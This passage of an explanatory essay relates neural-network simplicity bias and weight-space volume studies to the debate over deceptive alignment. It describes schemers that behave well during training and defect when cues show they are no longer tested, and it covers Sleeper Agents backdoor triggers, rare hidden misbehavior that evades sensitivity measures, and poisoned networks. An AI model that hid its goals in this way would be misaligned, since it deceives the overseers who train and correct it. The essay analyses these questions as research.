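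Chaotic tanh networks showed a different kind of mismatch. At a weight scale of 5, networks trained on MNIST had an error of 9.81%, against 41.0% for random draws from $P_B$. But a majority vote among those draws agreed with the trained networks on almost every image, so training produced roughly the average of the distribution, which is much more accurate than a typical draw.

### The volume hypothesis

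A related dispute concerns finite networks. In 2022, Chiang and co-workers proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that most of the weight settings that fit the training data, measured by volume, also generalize well.

Pakman and colleagues describe two later studies that reached opposite conclusions. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network fit the training set, and found that these networks generalized worse than those trained by SGD. Wider networks improved SGD's results but not those of random drawing. Random drawing becomes so slow as the training set grows that they used at most 32 examples. Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang (2026) used techniques from molecular simulation to estimate how much of the weight space has each combination of training and test performance. With larger training sets, the typical well-fitting network in many of their models generalized at least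 as well as one trained by carefully tuned SGD. In one case the advantage over SGD disappeared when the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement. They studied small convolutional networks whose weights, about 76,000 in the base model, could each be only $+1$ or $-1$, so they could measure volume by counting weight settings. They counted these with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. A random walk flips a few weights at a time while the algorithm estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk favors moves to combinations with low estimates, and each visit to a combination raises its estimate. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. The algorithm can therefore count settings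 that are far too rare to find by guessing.

The table shows test accuracy for the base model on MNIST. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the training images at every step, while SGD uses a small batch.

| Training images | Typical network that fits | Full-batch gradient descent | Advantage (points) | SGD | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 55.9% | 27.4 |
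| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 81.7% | 6.7 |

The advantage of gradient descent shrank as the training set grew, which fits both earlier results. The trend was less regular in other models. In a deeper network on MNIST, the advantage of full-batch gradient descent fell from 25.7 to 8.3 points and then rose to 12.6.

Any gap in accuracy must also shrink as both methods approach 100%, which is a reason to compare errors too. In the table, the typical network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's advantage grew by this measure. Against SGD the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it fell for both full-batch gradient descent and SGD. The reconciliation is therefore only partial, and it comes from networks with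 binary weights and at most 600 training images.

Still, the typical network did far better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Much of the generalization in these experiments therefore came from the architecture and the data rather than from gradient descent.

### Memory of the starting weights

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much the starting weights affect the trained network. They trained ResNet-9, a small image-recognition network with residual connections, on CIFAR-10, starting from random weights at 25 scales. Under plain SGD with small steps, the networks fit more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this gap almost unchanged.

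Adam reduced the spread to 4.3 points. Well-tuned SGD reduced it to zero and reached 94.2% accuracy. It used larger steps, momentum, a penalty on large weights and randomly altered copies of the images.

This spread measures how much the trained networks still depend on their initial weight scale. It doesn't measure how much they depend on the simplicity of their starting functions, which were probably about equally simple at every scale. These networks normalize their signals between layers, so multiplying all the random weights by a constant should hardly change the labels an untrained network gives. The prior over functions is then nearly the same at every scale, and so is $P_B$. Slow SGD can't have matched $P_B$ at both ends of a range from 58.6% to 85.0%, so a shared prior and a perfect fit do not guarantee similar generalization. All the networks had the same architecture, so the zero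 spread under the tuned recipe doesn't mean that training erased the simplicity bias.

### From random networks to trained ones

De Palma and colleagues' theorem describes typical random networks, but a network that fits a large training set is extremely atypical. If $V$ is the set of functions that lack some property, then

$$P(V \mid \text{fits the data}) \le \frac{P(V)}{P(U)}.$$

A property of nearly all random networks is therefore guaranteed to hold for nearly all those that fit the data only if exceptions to it are much rarer than networks that fit by chance. For large training sets, chance fits are extremely rare, whereas exceptions to the theorem's pattern are common, since even untrained networks have some inputs right next to the boundary. If the training set consists of every string labeled by its last bit, no network that fits it follows the pattern. Even if SGD matched $P_B$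 perfectly, the theorem would not guarantee the pattern in trained networks, because $P_B$ is conditioned on fitting the data.

The case for the prior therefore rests more on experiments than on the theorem. Mingard and colleagues separate why networks with so many weights generalize at all from why some generalize better than others. There is good evidence that the prior explains the first. Typical networks that fit 600 digits label 75% of new ones correctly, and weakening the prior hurts generalization on simple targets. The prior explains much less about why some networks generalize better than others. ResNet-9's accuracy on the same photographs ranged from 58.6% to 94.2%, depending on how Das and colleagues trained it. Mingard and colleagues themselves expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training method adds.

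## What the result implies for deceptive alignment

We can infer almost nothing from De Palma and colleagues' theorem about how likely deceptive alignment is. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) distinguishes deceptive alignment, also called scheming, from ordinary dishonesty. A language model that repeats a common programming mistake when it could write the correct code is dishonest in the ordinary sense, but it has no ulterior motive. A schemer behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later.

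A schemer and an honest model can behave identically during training, so the data can't determine which one results. The outcome depends on the inductive bias, which is why both sides of the debate appeal to simplicity.

No alignment text appears to rely on De Palma and colleagues' theorem itself. Hubinger cites Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling, and Carlsmith cites Mingard's summary of the same line of work. A forum post, *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?*, cites Valle Pérez and colleagues and takes "simple" to mean a short description. It predicts that a future voice assistant, asked for a story, would copy one from the internet rather than kidnap an author to write one, because the instructions for copying are shorter. Another post, *How complex are myopic imitators*, starts from the bias towards simple functions and compares deceptive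 models with harmless imitators using a measure close to program length. The theorem doesn't support that step, because it is about insensitivity to flipped input bits. *A brief note on simplicity bias* warns that short takeaways from Mingard's work are easy to misunderstand.

### The argument from simple goals

Hubinger considers a training process so thorough that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its designers want. Three kinds of model would do well. The first has the designers' goal built in. The second aims to find out what the designers want and do it. The third, the deceptive model, has some unrelated long-term goal and works out that it should do what the designers want for now.

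Hubinger then treats a model as three parts whose complexities add up:

$$K(\text{model}) = K(\text{world model}) + K(\text{optimization procedure}) + K(\text{goal}).$$

The world model is the information the model has about the world, and the optimization procedure is how it finds actions that achieve a goal. All three kinds of model need roughly the same information and planning ability, so only the last term, the goal, differs. A model with the designers' goal built in has to store that goal in full. A model that defers to the designers has to store a description that always picks out what they want. A deceptive model can store the simplest possible long-term goal, such as making paperclips, and infer what the designers want while it is running. As the designers' goal becomes more complex, only the deceptive model's goal stays the same size, so at some point the deceptive model becomes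 the simplest.

A deceptive model's extra reasoning takes computation, so a bias towards fast algorithms would favor honest models. Hubinger doubts this will help much. In one translation experiment, the smallest models that could fit the training data had the worst test performance, which gives developers a reason to avoid such a bias.

If training chose models with probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, every bit saved would double a model's odds. Hubinger doesn't know how large the gap is. Developers might overcome a 10-bit gap fairly easily, while a 10,000-bit gap might require a fundamentally different way of training.

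This argument assumes that training reaches much the same solution whatever route it takes. Hubinger argues separately that, if the route does matter, extending a half-trained model's existing goals into the long term is a small change that immediately gives the model a reason to do whatever training rewards. That second argument depends on the order in which a model acquires its knowledge and goals, so a theorem about random networks has no bearing on it.

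### Counting goals and counting functions

Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming also discusses a counting argument. According to this argument, many different goals would lead a model to scheme, whereas honest good behavior requires fairly specific ones. There are therefore "more" schemers among the models that do well in training, so we should expect training to produce one.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks always memorize their training data. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each, which makes $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$ possible functions. Of these, $19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$ agree with the training data. The fraction of those that also get at least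 half of the other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, but the network still generalized.

The network's architecture doesn't rule out functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. These networks fit the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained with SGD without that reward reached 98.5%.

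Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't assume options are equally likely just because we can list them. The probabilities we assign this way depend on how we divide up the options, and training doesn't choose uniformly from any such list. The sampling experiments with random networks support this conclusion, since some functions are many orders of magnitude more probable than others.

Hubinger replied in the comments on the essay that they counted the wrong things. Suppose we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit. If the first $n$ bits determine what the program does, the probability of getting those bits is $2^{-n}$, whatever the later bits are. A rule for addition takes few bits, while a program that memorizes sums has to store every one, so counting this way predicts generalization.

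Hubinger applies the same method to goals. Let $a$ be the number of bits in the simplest honest goal. A deceptive goal needs $l$ bits to make it long-term and $b$ bits to specify what it is about. If $a = 100$, $l = 60$ and $b = 70$, the honest goal is simpler than any particular deceptive one, which needs 130 bits. But if nearly any choice of the remaining 70 bits gives some long-term goal, the deceptive goals together have probability $2^{-60}$, which is about a trillion times the honest goal's $2^{-100}$.

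This answers the parallel with memorization, because a counting argument can imply both generalization and deception. But it assumes that training favors short programs and that $l$ is smaller than $a$. Belrose answered that networks don't search over programs of different lengths, and that a preference for short ones is a substantive assumption, not a neutral one. Hubinger acknowledged that he had no airtight argument about real networks. The experiments on random networks don't settle this, because they show a bias towards some compressible functions but not others.

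Carlsmith raises a different problem in his reply to the essay. Since networks don't simply memorize, training must favor some property that generalizing networks have. To use this as an argument against scheming, we would have to name the property and show that schemers lack it. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but schemers might be simpler than other models. It also isn't enough to say that training favors models that behave consistently, since a schemer pursues the same goal throughout.

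### Insensitivity and rare misbehavior

Belrose and Pope argue that networks favor low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer might not fit this pattern, because it has to change its behavior dramatically when subtle cues reveal that it is no longer in a test. Of the claims in the debate, this is the closest to De Palma and colleagues' theorem, which proves a version of this bias for untrained networks.

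But a function can have low average sensitivity and still misbehave in rare circumstances. Take any function of $n = 784$ bits and reverse its label only on strings where 20 particular bits are all 1. This affects one string in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million. Within the affected group, neighboring strings agree or disagree exactly as before. Only the pairs with one string inside the group and one outside can change, and each string inside has 20 neighbors outside. Each pair counts once for each of its two strings, so the average sensitivity changes by at most

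$$\frac{2 \times 20}{2^{20}} \approx 0.00004.$$

The average sensitivity of a typical random ReLU network is about 18, so this measure barely differs between a model that always behaves well and one that misbehaves in rare circumstances. Boundary distance, the number of flips from a string to the nearest one with another label, is more responsive, because that nearest string can belong to even a very rare group. But a random string is about 10 flips from the strings on which the model misbehaves and, in a random network, only four or five from the ordinary boundary, so for most strings the distance doesn't change.

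Other measures give different answers for the same example. An arbitrary choice of 20 bits out of 784 takes about 131 bits to describe, so a prior proportional to $2^{-K}$ could make the altered function $2^{131}$ times less likely. But a network with one hidden layer could force a chosen label on these strings with one extra neuron that has 20 incoming weights, an added constant and a large outgoing weight. If Hubinger is right, a schemer wouldn't have to store a list of cues, because it could use its world model to work out when misbehavior would succeed.

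Random networks may still compute the altered function far less often than the original, but the altered function's average sensitivity would not reveal this. Belrose and Pope would need to compare the probabilities of the two functions directly. They would also need to explain why the bias rules out scheming but not useful behavior, since a good assistant has to respond very differently when someone adds the word "not" to a request.

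In the comments, Hubinger points to the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which researchers trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Later safety training removed this behavior from small models but not from large ones. Another commenter objected that the researchers had put the behavior there deliberately, and Hubinger conceded that it was too strong to say the experiments "disprove" the opposing view. The experiments show that training can produce a large model with a hidden trigger, but not that ordinary training tends to produce one.

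### From simple functions to deceptive goals

The argument for worry needs the bias of random networks to carry over to training. Suppose it does, and SGD samples exactly from the prior over functions, restricted to those that fit the data. If an honest function $h$ and a deceptive function $d$ both fit, then

$$\frac{P_B(d \mid S)}{P_B(h \mid S)} = \frac{P(d)}{P(h)}.$$

We would need to know which of two extremely unusual functions, the schemer's or the honest model's, is more probable. De Palma and colleagues' theorem describes typical functions, so we can't use it to compare their probabilities. And if a schemer never sees an opportunity to misbehave, it may compute the same function as an honest model. In that case, a prior over functions can't distinguish them, though they might still occupy different volumes of weight space.

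The argument also depends on insensitive functions having short programs, which the theorem doesn't establish. The sampling experiments are better evidence because they measured compressibility. Even so, Sterkenburg cautions that a bias matching one compression method can only be a starting point for explaining generalization. The compressibility of a table with 128 entries is also very different from the length of a program that understands the world and plans.

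Next, a bias towards simple algorithms has to lead to a bias towards simple goals. Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of simplicity. Re-writing simplicity depends on how much code it would take to write the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Parameter simplicity depends on how many parameters (weights and added constants) the network uses for the algorithm. Carlsmith finds parameter simplicity easier to connect to training, because an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other tasks that improve performance.

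By that standard, a simpler goal may save very little. Both a schemer and an honest model need to understand concepts such as honesty, if only to behave as the designers want. The honest model needs extra parameters only to make a concept it already has into its goal. To estimate how many, Carlsmith supposes that a model has $2^{50}$ concepts that could serve as goals. An efficient code can identify each one with 50 bits. If the honest goal's code is about average in length and each bit takes one parameter, even the simplest deceptive goal saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters.

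Whether a saving of 50 bits is negligible depends on how training favors simplicity. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, freeing 50 out of a trillion hardly matters. But if training produces models with probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, a saving of 50 bits multiplies the simpler model's odds by about $10^{15}$, however large the model is. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works this way, but Hubinger's calculation depends on a similar assumption.

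The saving might also disappear because a schemer has to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect, which may take parameters that an honest model doesn't need. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks will have a separate part that holds a goal, since it is usually more efficient to build behavior for particular tasks than to keep a planner that could serve any goal. Carlsmith adds that the usual reason for expecting a simplicity bias doesn't extend to goals. Simple theories help a model predict a world with simple patterns, but there is no "true goal" for it to predict.

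A simple goal doesn't have to lead to deception. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that a bias towards simplicity can make a model learn a crude and dangerous substitute for human values, even if the data single out the right behavior. A model with such a substitute is misaligned, but it won't deceive anyone unless it also understands its training and has a reason to hide its goal.

Carlsmith notes that if selection for simple goals were strong and "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should produce hydrogen maximizers even if hydrogen never mattered in training. He is skeptical of this prediction. Strong selection for simple goals would also weaken the motive for scheming, because a model can't protect its current goal by performing well in training if training keeps replacing that goal with simpler ones.

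### Measuring the volume of trained networks

A more direct approach is to estimate how much of the space of weights produces a trained network's behavior. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) do this in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They start from the trained weights and move in a random direction until the network's outputs differ from the original ones by more than a small threshold. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the size of the surrounding region in which the network behaves almost the same. They then calculate the chance that randomly drawn starting weights would land in this region.

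A few unusually long directions account for most of the volume, and random directions usually miss them, so a simple estimate is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling more often in directions where the outputs change slowly, then correcting for the uneven sampling. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the chance at one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

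They also compared two image-recognition networks trained on CIFAR-10, an ordinary one and one they had "poisoned" by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. Both fit the training data, but the poisoned network generalized worse. Its volume was also smaller, even when they measured behavior only on training images that the two networks handled equally well. For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's after about 30,000 steps, when its performance on held-out images also became much worse.

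This comparison bears on deceptive alignment more directly than the theorem does, because the two networks behave alike on the training data and differently elsewhere, as an honest model and a schemer would. It needs no separate definition of "simple." If schemers also had smaller volumes, and training favored large volumes, that would be evidence against scheming.

Scherlis and Belrose hope that their method will eventually help detect scheming, but they haven't tested it on a schemer. Unlike a poisoned network, which fails on ordinary new images, a schemer might do well on nearly everything. Their estimates also cover only the region around one set of trained weights, whereas a function's total probability includes every region whose weights compute it. Volume predicts what training will produce only if training favors large regions. Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't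 sample exactly in proportion to the prior and the fit to the data.

The method may also be too coarse. The estimate for Pythia 31M corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, with an unknown error, so it couldn't reveal an advantage of 50 bits. Rare misbehavior is a further problem because the extra neuron in the 20-bit example is inactive on almost every input. Its outgoing weight could change a lot without affecting the network's behavior on a test set of ordinary inputs, so that weight would hardly reduce the measured volume.
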